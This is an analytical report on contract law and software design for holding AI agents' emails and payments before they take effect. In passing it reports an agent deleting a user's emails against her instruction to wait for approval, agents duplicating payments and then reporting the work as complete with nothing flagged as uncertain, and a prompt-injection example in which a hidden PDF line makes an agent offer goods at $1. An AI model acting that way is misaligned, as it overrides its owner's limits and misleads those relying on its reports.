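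Once the offer arrives, it takes effect, and the sender can end it only by revoking it. The revocation has to reach the client before the client sends an acceptance. The sender can't revoke an offer that indicates it is irrevocable, for example by setting a fixed time for acceptance, or one on which the client has reasonably relied. The sender can withdraw even these offers, because withdrawal stops an offer before it takes effect.

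Withdrawal was useful when offers travelled by letter, because a seller who posted an offer on Monday and regretted it on Tuesday could send a telegram that arrived first. *International Sales Law* (2005) says that a letter counts as arriving when it is delivered to the client's place of business or mailing address, whether or not anyone opens it. The CISG Advisory Council (2003), a group of scholars who interpret the convention, treats an email as arriving when it enters the recipient's server, if the recipient has agreed, at least implicitly, to receive such messages there. In the example, that happens a second or two after the email leaves the outbox, so a second email is unlikely to overtake it. Holding the email in the outbox therefore gives the sender time to withdraw the offer, as Article 15 did for offers sent by letter.

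Common-law countries such as England and the US also have the postal rule, under which an acceptance sent by post takes effect when the sender posts it. In *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* (1880), a seller in Cardiff posted an offer of tinplate to a buyer in New York on 1 October, then posted a revocation on 8 October. The buyer accepted by telegram on 11 October, and the revocation arrived on 20 October. The English court held that there was a contract because the acceptance took effect when the buyer sent it, before the revocation took effect on arrival.

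Under English law, an acceptance sent by phone or telex takes effect when it arrives, not when it is sent, as it would under the postal rule. Courts would probably treat email the same way. An acceptance also takes effect on arrival under the CISG, but the party who made the offer can no longer revoke it once the other party has sent an acceptance.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, a message counts as sent once it enters a system outside the sender's control. It counts as received once it enters a system the recipient uses for such messages and can retrieve them from, even if nobody knows it is there. The UN's Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 has similar rules for contracts between businesses in different countries. An email in the supplier's own outbox is therefore still unsent. It is less clear whether an email has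 been sent if the mail provider is holding it on its servers, but in either case the client hasn't received it, so there is no offer yet.

### One email at four moments

The table applies the CISG to the $60 offer, assuming that nothing in the email makes it irrevocable.

| When the owner notices | Where things stand | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:20 | The email is still in the outbox | Delete it, and no offer ever exists |
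| 10:05 | The email is on the client's server, unread | Revoke the offer |
| 10:30 | The client has read the email but hasn't replied | Revoke the offer, unless the client has reasonably relied on it |
| 11:10 | The client sent an acceptance at 11:00 | Ask the client to let it off, or argue that the mistake makes the contract invalid |

The supplier can revoke this offer until the client accepts it, almost as easily at 10:30 as at 10:05. Whether the client has read the email makes little difference, though it would matter if the email had leaked a secret. If the client also uses an agent, acceptance could come within seconds.

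Recalling an email in Exchange may not revoke the offer it contained. Suppose the client reads the offer at 10:20 and the supplier recalls it at 10:30. The email disappears, but a revocation has to reach the client, who may get no notice of the recall. The client could reply "yes" from memory at 11:00 and would have a good argument that the offer still stood. The supplier should therefore also send a message revoking the offer. If the client never opened the original, the deletion helps, because nobody can accept an offer they haven't seen.

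A hold is most useful when the offer in an email would be hard to revoke. If the agent had added "this price is valid until Friday", the supplier might have been unable to revoke the offer from the moment it arrived, though lawyers disagree about whether a deadline alone makes an offer irrevocable under the CISG. English law would let the supplier revoke before Friday unless the client had given something in return for keeping the offer open. An agent could easily add such a phrase just to sound helpful. The mail software could look for such wording and hold those emails longer.

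Acceptances are riskier still. Suppose a timber merchant offers the supplier 50 tonnes of oak, and the agent replies "accepted" when the owner wanted only five. The reply forms a contract as soon as it arrives, so the supplier has no time to revoke it. Under the CISG, the supplier can withdraw an acceptance only if the withdrawal arrives before or at the same time as the acceptance. A digest of court decisions by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, lists no reported cases applying this rule. An owner who will check only one kind of email before it goes out could reasonably choose acceptances.

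Businesses can also write a hold into their contracts. Butler and Mueller (2016) point out in *Acceptance of an Offer* that the CISG's rules on acceptance aren't mandatory. For example, the supplier and the merchant could agree that either may cancel an emailed order within two hours.

A simpler option is for the agent to end each quotation with "subject to our written confirmation". The quotation is then only an invitation, and the client's yes is an offer that the supplier can refuse. This works as a default-cancel rule, because there is no contract until the supplier confirms. But the client has to wait and may buy elsewhere in the meantime. The safeguard also fails if the agent can send the confirmation itself.

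### When nobody at the company read the message

The supplier can't escape the contract just by showing that no person wrote or read the email. Under section 14 of UETA, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. Article 12 of the Electronic Communications Convention likewise prevents anyone from challenging a contract solely because no person reviewed each step.

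UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting also deals with attribution, or which person an automated action belongs to. The UN General Assembly recommended it to states in December 2024, but it has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes an effort to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts.

The Model Law and its official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) cover unpredictable systems as well as those that always give the same output for the same input. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, it applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controls how it operates and who benefits. Here, all three point to the supplier, even if another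 company built the agent. Any claim the supplier has against that company is left to other law.

Under an optional article that softens the rule, the client can't rely on an automated action if the supplier could not reasonably have expected it and the client knew, or should have known, that the supplier didn't expect it. For example, a client offered $90 chairs for $60 might take the price for a discount, but should suspect a mistake if the price is 60 cents.

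Prompt injection makes the first condition harder to apply. Suppose a hidden line in a PDF makes the agent offer the chairs at $1. The guide lists third-party interference among the situations the article covers, and a client could hardly claim to have taken the price seriously. But the client might argue that the supplier should have expected something like this, because prompt injection is a well-known weakness. The supplier could answer that knowing such attacks happen does not mean expecting this particular offer. The supplier's argument seems better because the guide focuses on the particular action, but a court might disagree if the supplier had ignored earlier attacks.

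A business can also be liable for an automated statement that isn't an offer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his tickets, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Liability depended on his relying on the answer when he bought the tickets, so a prompt correction could probably have prevented it.

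### Rights to undo an input error

UETA and the Electronic Communications Convention let people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's system. Suppose a café manager types 110 chairs instead of 11 on a supplier's ordering page, which accepts the order with no confirmation screen. Under section 10 of UETA, she can avoid the order if she promptly tells the supplier about the error, takes reasonable steps to return any chairs that arrive and hasn't used or benefited from them. Article 14 of the Convention gives her a similar right to withdraw the part of the message that contains the error. A confirmation screen showing the quantity would normally remove both rights, because they apply only if the system gave her no chance to correct the mistake.

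Neither right covers a mistake by the supplier's own agent. UETA requires an error by an individual dealing with *another* person's electronic agent, and the Convention requires an input error by a natural person. When the agent writes $60 instead of $90, no person has made the error. If the owner typed the wrong price in the instructions, a person did make the error, but while dealing with the supplier's own system. If the client handles its email by hand, the other side has no automated system.

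UNCITRAL's Convention covers people's input errors, and the optional article in its Model Law covers unexpected automated actions. The optional article is harder to use because the supplier would have to show that its client should have spotted the unexpected action, while the café manager, under the Convention, doesn't have to show that the supplier should have spotted her mistake.

Lawmakers could reasonably extend the input-error right to agents, since the owner's written instruction to charge $90 may be better evidence of an error than a person's memory of what they meant to type. But owners might use the right to escape bad bargains. If timber prices rose the day after the sale, the owner could claim that the agent should have asked for more, and the client would struggle to disprove this if the instructions were vague. A short deadline would reduce this risk, but the right would then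 help only owners who check their agents' work soon after it goes out.

### Quoine v B2C2: trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) deals with a mistake that no person saw until the trades were over. Quoine ran an exchange for digital currencies, and B2C2 traded there with a program that needed very little human help. The trouble began with a change of passwords in April 2017:

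1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to make the necessary changes to the program that placed its own orders. That program, which by Quoine's estimate accounted for around 98% of market-making trades on the exchange, stopped placing new orders.
2. By 19 April, the market in ether and bitcoin had almost run out of orders. Based on the few that were left, Quoine's software calculated that two customers might not be able to repay the ether they had borrowed. It began buying ether for them automatically, at the best available price.
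3. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other people's orders. When there were too few, it used a fallback price that its programmer had set in advance, 10 bitcoin for each ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.
4. The exchange matched the two sides in 13 trades and settled them automatically. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

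Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. In a separate risk statement on its website, Quoine warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that it hadn't given users enough notice to make this part of the agreement. Unlike a stock exchange, Quoine therefore had no agreed rule for cancelling trades at extreme prices, and it had broken its contract with B2C2 unless the trades were invalid.

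Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake about a basic term can undo a contract if the other side knew about it. A contract may also be undone if the other side should have known and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted, and at what time.

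The majority of four judges looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew between writing the program and the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he hadn't. Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the program running when the market was empty, and had already lowered it from 50 bitcoin to 10. He knew the program might place orders at that price but thought it unlikely that anyone would accept them. He learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades.

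The majority also didn't think the customers had made the right kind of mistake, which had to be about the terms of a trade. Both sides' programs had worked as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly.

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal and ask whether they would still have gone ahead. The majority refused because the parties had chosen to trade through programs without bargaining for a right to review the result, and it wouldn't give them a "last look" they hadn't arranged. A court may also refuse to supply a hold afterwards for someone who sent an agent out without one.

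Judge Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of what B2C2 thought. Mance considered it unfair for B2C2 to keep a gain it immediately recognised as the result of an error, when Quoine could easily reverse the trades and nobody else had relied on them. He accepted that a court could refuse to undo the trades if B2C2's program had already resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer.

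The majority's rule makes it easier for traders to know whether a trade is binding. Mance's rule seems fairer when the price is off by a factor of 250, but courts would have to decide how large an error must be to qualify. Neither rule would help the supplier much, because its client could have thought $60 was a generous discount.

B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but didn't get the bitcoin back. Bitcoin's price had risen so much by the trial that the judge thought it would be too harsh to make Quoine return the coins. He left the amount of damages to be decided later.

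### Agents that don't follow fixed rules

The majority could look to the programmer because B2C2's program was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so Boonen had chosen the fallback price. But nobody at the supplier, or at the company that trained its agent's language model, chose to offer chairs at $60. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

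Courts could still ask what the person running the agent learned before the contract was made, which the majority in *Quoine* also thought relevant. A hold can change what that person knows. Suppose the timber merchant mistakenly offers oak at a hundredth of its usual price, and the supplier's agent drafts an acceptance. If the acceptance goes out immediately, nobody at the supplier knows about the mistake. If the owner sees the draft in the outbox, realises the price is a mistake and lets the acceptance go out, the merchant has a much better case for undoing the contract. The supplier could therefore lose a windfall because of the hold, though it had little right to expect one.

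English law already accepts some contracts that no person has reviewed. In a 2007 decision that the Singapore Court of Appeal later drew on, the English High Court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued without their knowledge. In *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, the law firm Browne Jacobson says it is still doubtful whether fully autonomous systems can meet the requirements of intention and agreement. The 2007 decision makes this doubt look overstated for routine orders. But those insurers had set the criteria for each policy in advance, while an agent's owner may have given it only a general instruction.

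The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, leaves such questions open in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The paper doesn't propose reforms, according to MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025). Wiggin's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI and the law* highlights the paper's concern about "liability gaps", in which no person or company is liable for harm that an AI system causes.

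One response would be to make some AI systems legal persons, as companies are. The Commission thought it unclear whether any current system was advanced enough, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. It would be an odd solution for the $60 chairs, because the supplier is already an obvious party to hold responsible, and a client who could sue only the agent might find that it had no money.

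The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts proposals for European law, has moved towards protecting consumers who use agents. Its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) attribute an automated decision to whoever operates the system. In April 2025 the institute adopted model rules on "digital assistants" that buy things for consumers (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer*, 2025). Article 22 of these rules limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, according to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*.

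Suppose a customer asks an assistant to buy one chair and it buys 40. Under a rule like this, the customer might not have to pay, and the shop would bear the cost of taking the chairs back. At the same webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this was fair to traders. The shop didn't choose the assistant and can't inspect it. But the shop could hold unusually large orders until the customer confirmed them, which would cost it little if such orders are rare. The model rules are only a proposal, so for now the customer would have to rely on existing law.

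### Cooling-off periods

The most useful existing right for that customer may be the cooling-off period, a time set by law in which a buyer can withdraw from a contract without giving a reason. EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from a purchase made online, by phone or at their door. They don't have to show that there was an error, or whether they or their agent made it.

For goods, the 14 days run from delivery. If an agent orders the wrong chair on 1 June and it arrives on 10 June, the customer has until 24 June. This starting point may matter more than the length of the period, because the customer can notice the mistake when the chair arrives. A thirty-second hold ends before most owners know about the order.

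Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell to EU consumers through a website or app have also had to provide an online withdrawal function (a cancel button) wherever the right to withdraw applies. The customer identifies the contract and confirms the withdrawal, and the trader must acknowledge it with the date and time. This removes much of the effort of finding the right address and writing a letter, but the customer may still have to pay to return the goods.

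The right doesn't cover many of the things people ask agents to do. It excludes flights, as well as hotel rooms and catering booked for a particular date, because the seller may be unable to find another customer in time. It also excludes goods made to the customer's specifications. Businesses don't have the right, so it wouldn't release the furniture supplier from its contract for 50 tonnes of oak.

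The US has no general equivalent. A federal rule lets buyers cancel certain sales until midnight on the third business day, but it is aimed at sales made at the buyer's home or at temporary premises such as a hotel room. The sale must be worth at least $25 at the buyer's home or $130 at a temporary location. The rule doesn't cover purchases made entirely online, by post or by phone, so an agent's online order falls outside it. The buyer then depends on state law or the shop's returns policy.

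People seem to use these rights very unevenly. Researchers at the University of Bamberg estimated that German online shoppers sent back about a quarter of their parcels in 2021. That figure includes returns under shops' own policies, so it overstates the use of the legal right. In the US, the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses subject to cooling-off rules and reported in 2014 that few customers cancelled. The two groups bought different things in different ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that online shoppers expect to be able to return purchases, while many people who sign a contract at home may never take in the written notice of their right.

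An agent could make that problem worse. For services, the EU's 14 days usually run from the date of the contract, and no parcel arrives to alert the customer. If an agent signs its owner up for the wrong subscription, the trader may send notice of the right to withdraw to an inbox that the agent manages. The owner might learn about the subscription only from a card statement a month later, after the 14 days have ended.

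## Held agent actions: what happens when nobody answers

Software that holds an agent's actions, such as payments, needs a rule set in advance for what happens when the owner doesn't answer, because the owner may be asleep or on a flight when the request arrives. The law has a similar rule for unwanted subscriptions. If a customer leaves a notice about one unread for 14 days, they usually have to keep paying, because the law treats silence as a decision to stay in the contract.

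### What Google and Anthropic ask before an agent sends

On 24 November 2026, Google announced that outside AI agents would need the user's confirmation for some actions in Google Workspace, its office software for organisations. According to Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026), these include sending email outside the company, changing who can open a file in Google Drive and editing data in bulk. Administrators set the policy, and a log records each approval. Agents can still write drafts without asking. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) had already listed human approval settings in August among the controls for automations that users build themselves.

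The confirmation step is part of Google's connection tools, which agents will have to use from 1 February 2027. Many agents now connect through the same interfaces as ordinary programs. Google built those for "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent", it said in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. (An OAuth token is the digital pass a program gets when a user grants it access.) Because the confirmation step is outside the model, an agent that loses its instructions, as Summer Yue's did, shouldn't be able to skip it.

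Most agents have no email sends to confirm yet. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, points out that Google's Gmail server lets an agent create a draft but not send, reply or forward. Google offers the sending tools only to partners. So an ordinary agent's email stays in the drafts folder until a person sends it, which works like default-cancel with no deadline. The agent also can't change a draft through the server after creating it, so it can't replace the text once the owner has read it. Google's command-line tool, for agents that run on the user's own computer, may allow more. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* reports that both the server and the command-line tool ask for confirmation before sending email.

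Neither Mynavi News nor Help Net Security mentions what happens to a request that nobody answers. Google plans "time-limited approvals", but Help Net Security lists them alongside permissions and usage quotas, so they are probably permissions that expire, such as permission to send email for the next hour. Until such a permission expired, the agent might send without any hold.

Anthropic's Claude can send email from a user's Gmail account with or without asking first. Engadget says Claude asks by default, but the same article warns that users don't see an email before Claude sends it unless they have the right setting on. These statements conflict, so users should check the setting before they connect an inbox. Engadget doesn't mention a timer in either mode.

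Developers who build their own agents can use common toolkits to add a pause or an approval flag. *Right to History* compares LangGraph's pause and the flag in OpenAI's toolkit, but describes no expiry rule for either. If a request never expires, the owner could approve it a week later, when the supplier may already have paid the invoice some other way.

### The two defaults on an overnight payment

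Under both default-proceed and default-cancel, the owner can stop the action by objecting during the hold or release it by approving. The rules differ only when the owner does neither before the hold ends, in which case default-proceed executes the action and default-cancel discards it.

Suppose the furniture supplier's agent orders a £2,000 payment to a timber merchant at 22:00, and the payment software holds it until 06:00. The owner is notified immediately but is already asleep. If the payment is correct, default-proceed pays the merchant on time, while default-cancel leaves the bill unpaid until the owner notices. If the account number came from a fraudster's invoice, default-proceed sends the money before the owner wakes up, while default-cancel keeps it in the account.

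The formulas from earlier sections can compare the rules. As before, p is the chance that the payment is wrong, L the loss if a wrong one goes through, and d the chance that the owner recognises a mistake when they look. Let r be the chance that the owner looks before the hold ends, and B the cost when a correct payment lapses. If an owner who looks always responds, and cancelling always works, the average loss per payment is

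default-proceed: p × (1 − r × d) × L

default-cancel: p × r × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × B

The table applies this to 1,000 overnight payments, of which 10 are wrong. Each wrong payment costs £2,000, the owner spots three quarters of the mistakes they look at, and each lapse costs £10 in late fees and extra work.

| Chance that the owner looks | Wrong payments sent: proceed | Wrong payments sent: cancel | Correct payments that lapse: cancel | Total loss: proceed | Total loss: cancel |
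|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.25 | 0.25 | 891 | £18,500 | £9,410 |
| 50% | 6.25 | 1.25 | 495 | £12,500 | £7,450 |
| 90% | 3.25 | 2.25 | 99 | £6,500 | £5,490 |

Under default-proceed, the only error is sending wrong payments, which happens less often when the owner checks more. Under default-cancel, correct payments can also lapse because nobody answers. More checking reduces these lapses but increases the number of wrong payments sent, because the owner will sometimes approve a bad one.

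Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

(1 − r) × [p × L − (1 − p) × B]

The chance of recognising a mistake doesn't affect the comparison, because an owner who looks makes the same decision under either rule. The rules differ only in how they treat unseen payments, so r affects how much better one rule is, but not which one. Default-cancel is better when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × B, which here means when a lapse costs less than about £20. If the merchant charged £30 for a late payment, default-proceed would be better at every value of r below 100%.

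This assumes that owners behave the same way under both rules, which is doubtful. People have more reason to open a queue if ignoring it stops their work, but they may also start approving everything in it without reading it.

### How much silence tells you

An owner's silence would justify a payment if it showed that they had no objection. The chance that a payment is correct, given that nobody objected, is

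(1 − p) / (1 − p × r × d)

Before the hold, the chance is 99%. If the owner looks at one payment in ten, eight hours of silence raise it only to 99.07%, so the silence is almost worthless as evidence. If the software records that the owner opened the request and didn't object, the chance rises to 99.75%. A payment app could therefore apply default-proceed only to requests that the owner has opened, though someone can open a notification without reading it.

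Mistakes under default-cancel are also usually easier to repair. The owner can reissue a lapsed payment in the morning, but needs the recipient's or the bank's help to reverse a completed one. Unseen payments are also riskier than average, because an attacker who can choose the hour would choose the middle of the night. Beanstalk's attacker succeeded after a single day in which nobody understood the proposal.

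The case for default-proceed is that most held actions are fine. In the 10% row, default-cancel stops nine more wrong payments than default-proceed but blocks 891 correct ones. An owner who finds unpaid bills every morning has good reason to switch the safeguard off, which can be easy, as with Claude's setting for sending without approval.

Default-cancel can be the better safeguard even if many owners switch it off. Without any hold, the average loss in the example is £20 per payment. In the 10% row, it is £18.50 with default-proceed and £9.41 with default-cancel. About 86% of owners would have to switch default-cancel off before default-proceed did better overall. If £10 is only the average cost of a lapse, that share could be higher, because owners with the costliest lapses would probably switch it off first and those who kept it would lose less than £9.41 per payment on average.

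The supplier can set different defaults for different payments. Suppose only one payment in 1,000 is wrong when the payee is familiar and the amount matches an invoice the owner has approved. When nobody reviews such a payment, the expected loss is £2 if it goes through and about £10 if it lapses, so default-proceed is better. If one payment in 20 to a new payee is wrong, the figures are £100 and £9.50, so default-cancel is better. The same reasoning applies to Gmail's choice to send anyway when the browser closes, because the person who clicked Send had just written the message.

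### The hold in "Right to History"

*Right to History* gives an explicit rule for silence. Its prototype, PunkGo, assigns each agent a budget of units it calls energy and lets the owner list the actions that need approval. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units and asks to change a record on that list, which costs 15:

1. PunkGo sets aside 15 units, logs the request and tells the agent that the action is on hold. The agent can carry on with other work.
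2. If the owner approves, PunkGo submits the action again from the start. It rechecks the agent's permissions, because they may have changed during the wait.
3. If the owner rejects the request, the agent loses 3 units, which is 20% of the amount set aside, and gets the other 12 back.
4. If the request has a time limit and the limit passes, PunkGo treats it as rejected and charges the same 3 units.

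The charge discourages an agent from sending request after request to find out what gets through. It is only partial because charging the full amount would punish agents for asking properly. The 20% is adjustable and roughly matches the share of the processing that takes place before a decision. The charge limits a flood of requests but may not prevent one, since an agent with 1,000 units could still make 329 rejected requests in a row.

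It also penalizes agents when their owners are asleep. If 66 requests build up overnight, they lock 990 of the 1,000 units, and the agent has to stop nearly all its other paid work. When the requests expire, the agent loses 198 units, even if every request was sensible.

The time limit is optional, and without one, a request apparently stays open and keeps its units locked until someone answers. The second permission check helps with late approvals, but it doesn't test whether the action still makes sense. For example, an agent may still have permission to pay an invoice that the owner paid by hand the day before.

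A more basic gap for outbound actions is that PunkGo records what agents do but doesn't carry out the actions itself. An agent runs a program itself and then submits the result, including a fingerprint of the output, so a hold at that point would seem to delay only the record. To stop a payment, the supplier would need payment software that waits for PunkGo's approval before sending the money. The published tests show that the log and the budget work as designed, but they don't measure how real owners respond to requests.

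### Undo deadlines that pass along a chain

In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) design a program that turns plain-language requests into computer commands and blocks calls to outside services unless the user gives permission. To avoid a prompt for each call, they suggest that the program skip a blocked call and anything that depends on its result, carry on with other work, and ask only when nothing else is left to do. They say one data-analysis task with four outside calls would then need a single prompt. An owner is more likely to open one list in the morning than forty notifications, but may read each item less carefully.

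They also propose a way to handle actions that have already gone ahead. Each outside service would return an "undo context" with its reply, which explains how to reverse the action and by when. If that service called others, it would combine their deadlines with its own, for example by taking the earliest:

D = min(D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ)

Here D₀ is the service's own deadline, and the others come from the services it called. Suppose the supplier's agent orders a delivery at noon. The delivery company hires a van that it can cancel until 18:00 and a loading crew that it can cancel until 15:00. If the company's own deadline is 17:00, it tells the agent that the order can be undone until 15:00, and the agent doesn't have to know about the crew.

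If nobody answers, the action goes ahead by default, and the owner can see the deadline for undoing it. The agent's software could also use that deadline to decide when to ask the owner before acting. If an order placed at 22:00 can be undone only until 06:00, the owner will probably sleep through the whole period, so the software could ask in the evening or wait until morning.

A single deadline loses information. At 16:00 it is too late to undo the whole delivery, but the company could still save the cost of the van. Gyawali and colleagues point out that some services might undo an action without refunding the payment, and others might not allow undoing at all. Undo contexts are a proposal for future services, and their value would depend on many companies providing them.

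### When a held call looks like a failed one

Suppose the payment software doesn't reply to the agent until the owner answers. The agent's call times out after a minute. The agent checks the list of completed payments, doesn't find the £2,000 payment and orders it again. The queue now contains the payment twice, and both copies look correct. Under default-proceed, both go out at 06:00. Under default-cancel, both lapse if the owner doesn't answer, but an owner who approved the first request may also approve the second, thinking the first approval failed.

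*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle calls with an unclear outcome. It ran nine recent models and three commercial agent programs through 25,930 simulated tasks, such as billing customers and announcing a software release. The instructions for each task were to do everything exactly once. The simulation then introduced faults and kept a hidden record of how many times each action actually took place.

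When an action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked before trying again and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When a request timed out but took effect 90 seconds later, the strongest models created a duplicate in 56% of cases, usually because they checked too early and found nothing. Their duplicate rate was highest, at 74%, when the network delivered one request twice, which gave them no error to react to.

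Li's study covers network faults, not approval holds, but an unexplained hold would look to the agent just like the late request. Li also proves that checking the records can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent always completes a task within time T if its first request was lost, and completed actions appear in the records after a lag of λ. Until the agent tries again, it sees the same things whether the first request was lost or delayed, so it will always create a duplicate if the first request takes effect after a delay longer than T + λ. An agent that reliably replaces a lost payment within an hour would therefore also duplicate a payment that was silently held overnight.

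Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows how long the delay can be. With a fixed 90-second delay, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of tasks exactly right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited an hour still got only 84% right, and the average task took 50 minutes.

Idempotency keys worked much better. An idempotency key is a label that the agent attaches to a request, and a service that receives the same label twice carries out the action only once. When every service in the simulation accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of tasks without further help, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key. A few came from agents that changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "retry1" to it.

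The payment software should therefore respond immediately that the payment is on hold, as PunkGo does, and give a reference number and the time when the hold ends. It should also accept a key, so that it can merge a second order for the same invoice with the first. Developers also need to check for automatic retries, because ordinary software between an agent and a service often repeats a failed call without notifying the agent. In Li's tests, such retries cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

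Owners can't rely on the agent to report the problem. In 90% of the tasks where an agent had duplicated something, it reported the work as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Agents could ask a simulated human operator for help but rarely did. When Li made the operator stop answering, the duplicate rate barely changed (26%, compared with 28%).

### Problems the agent mentions too late

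Even an agent that detects a problem may mention it only after acting. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The search result showed one reservation but a count of two matches. A careful agent would look at the second one or ask which flight the user meant.

Across 36 models, most of them not the newest, agents cancelled anyway in 54% of runs. They cancelled in 20% of runs when the search listed both reservations. Three of the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI always opened the second reservation and never cancelled. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, cancelled a reservation in about half its runs. In 63% of those runs, it mentioned the other reservation in its final message, after it had already cancelled one.

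Zhao and colleagues argue that telling the user about a doubt is enough only while the action can still be undone. A hold would give late warnings of this kind some value. If the airline's software held the cancellation for ten minutes, the user could read that another reservation matched and stop the cancellation.

But agents can become less careful when an action can be undone. In a further test with 13 of the older models, the agents could read in the tool's description that the action was reversible, and they had a tool for restoring the record. Several agents that had previously held back now acted more often, by 21 to 44 percentage points for four of them on one set of tasks. The agents seldom warned the user when they acted. With the two-reservation search, 12 of the 13 acted at least sometimes, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they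 acted.

Li found something similar when one safeguard told agents that it would check before letting them repeat a request. GPT-6 Sol, a strong model, then asked the human operator for help less often. Its rate of duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71% because the safeguard's check couldn't detect those requests either.

An agent that doesn't know about a hold may repeat the call, but one that knows may take less care. A reasonable compromise is to leave the hold out of the tool's description and mention it only in the reply to a held call. This may help only for a while, because the agent will learn about the hold from the first such reply. It is also unclear whether the newest models would take less care, because the undo test didn't include them.

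Sometimes the agent makes a mistake without having any doubt to report. Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned only the second customer, 13 models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning it, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The supplier's original mistake, a quotation sent to a client with a similar name, could easily happen this way. The confirmation request should therefore come from software that searches the address book itself and shows the owner any similar names. In the simulated shop, a search that returned an account only if the customer's street matched prevented all of these errors when customers gave the right street.

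### A stop control that reaches the queue

Default-proceed also depends on s, the chance that an attempt to cancel works. When OpenClaw was deleting Summer Yue's emails, r and d were effectively 100%, but s was zero until she reached her computer.

In the table's last row, default-proceed stops 6.75 of the 10 wrong payments if the cancel button works and none if it doesn't. Default-cancel stops 7.75 either way, because nobody has to press anything to stop a payment. Yue's instruction to wait for her approval was a default-cancel rule. If software outside the agent had enforced it, the broken stop control wouldn't have mattered.

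Google Workspace administrators can withdraw an agent's access from their console without the agent's cooperation, and Google says this takes effect immediately. Google plans to extend this control to users. Until then, an employee who sees a colleague's agent misbehaving at 23:00 may have to find an administrator.

Withdrawing the agent's access may not stop actions that are already queued. In the safer email design described earlier, a separate program sends the held drafts with its own permission. If the owner cuts off only the agent, that program will still send whatever is waiting when the hold ends. PunkGo avoids part of this problem by checking the agent's permissions again before it releases an action. Under default-proceed, the supplier needs one button that both stops the agent and freezes the queue. It can test the button by having the agent order a £1 payment to another of the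 company's accounts, then trying to stop the payment from the owner's phone.

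## Choosing the length of a hold, and tasks that cannot wait

A stop button helps only if the hold lasts long enough for someone to press it. A longer hold gives the owner more time to notice a mistake, but it also delays every correct action.

### The best length

The basic test for a hold compares the average loss it prevents, p × L × s × F(w), with the cost of waiting. To find the best length w, assume that detection follows the curve

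F(w) = a × (1 − e^(−w/τ))

Here a is the share of mistakes that someone would notice if the hold never ended, and τ (tau) sets the pace. People notice 63% of those mistakes within τ minutes and 86% within 2τ. If waiting costs c per minute, the average gain from a hold is

p × L × s × a × (1 − e^(−w/τ)) − c × w

Each extra minute costs c but catches fewer mistakes than the minute before. The best hold ends when the saving from one more minute has fallen to c, which gives

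w* = τ × ln(p × L × s × a / (τ × c))

If the fraction is below 1, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best hold is zero.

The table uses invented numbers. One action in 100 is wrong (p = 1%), cancelling always works (s = 1), a is 0.7 and τ is 20 minutes.

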